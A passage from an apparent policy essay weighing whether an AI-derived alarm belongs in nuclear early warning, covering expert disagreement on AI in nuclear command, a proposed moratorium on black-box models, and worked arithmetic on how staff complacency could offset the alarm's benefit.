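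Observers disagree about how far AI has already been integrated into nuclear systems. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to integrate it directly into nuclear command. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, June 2026) that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than other uses. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* stated in September that integration was under way without adequate safeguards. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a nuclear system. Shanahan expects AI to influence nuclear decisions indirectly, through ordinary intelligence and surveillance, possibly without the decision-makers knowing.

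### Should anyone build it?

A commenter on *The Moonrise Problem* objected that nobody can estimate the alarm's chance of failure, and this is true of missed attacks. Messmer likewise expects that a system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread the signals of a nuclear crisis. Tao proposes a moratorium on "black box" models in nuclear decision support, including high-level early warning, until they become more robust and easier to explain.

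Existing radars, satellites and duty officers also have unknown miss rates in a nuclear attack. If an unknown miss rate were reason enough to reject a warning system, countries would have to switch off the ones they have. Those systems are already semi-automated, as Agahi notes, so the choice is not simply between humans and machines.

This reply is only partly convincing. Engineers know what a radar responds to, and physics gives them good reason to expect an attacking missile to return an echo. They have no comparable reason to expect a response from a latent whose meaning they inferred from simulations. But a new alarm need not replace the radars. If all it can do is prompt people to look, they are no worse off when it misses an attack than they would be without the alarm, provided they keep looking as carefully as before.

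Whether the alarm helps could depend on whether staff stay as careful once they have it. Suppose the existing systems and their staff miss 10% of attacks, and an alarm based on the latent would catch half of those. Adding it reduces the misses to 5%. But if the staff come to rely on it and miss 20% on their own, the total returns to 10%, the same as with no alarm. If the latent shares a proxy with the existing systems and the alarm catches only a tenth of the attacks they miss, the total is 9% with careful staff and 18% with complacent staff, and the latter is much worse than having no alarm.

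Officers could keep their judgment independent by writing down their own assessment on a fixed schedule, without seeing the latent's value. That would work for routine checks, but an alarm that sounds between checks has to interrupt the officers before they have formed a view.
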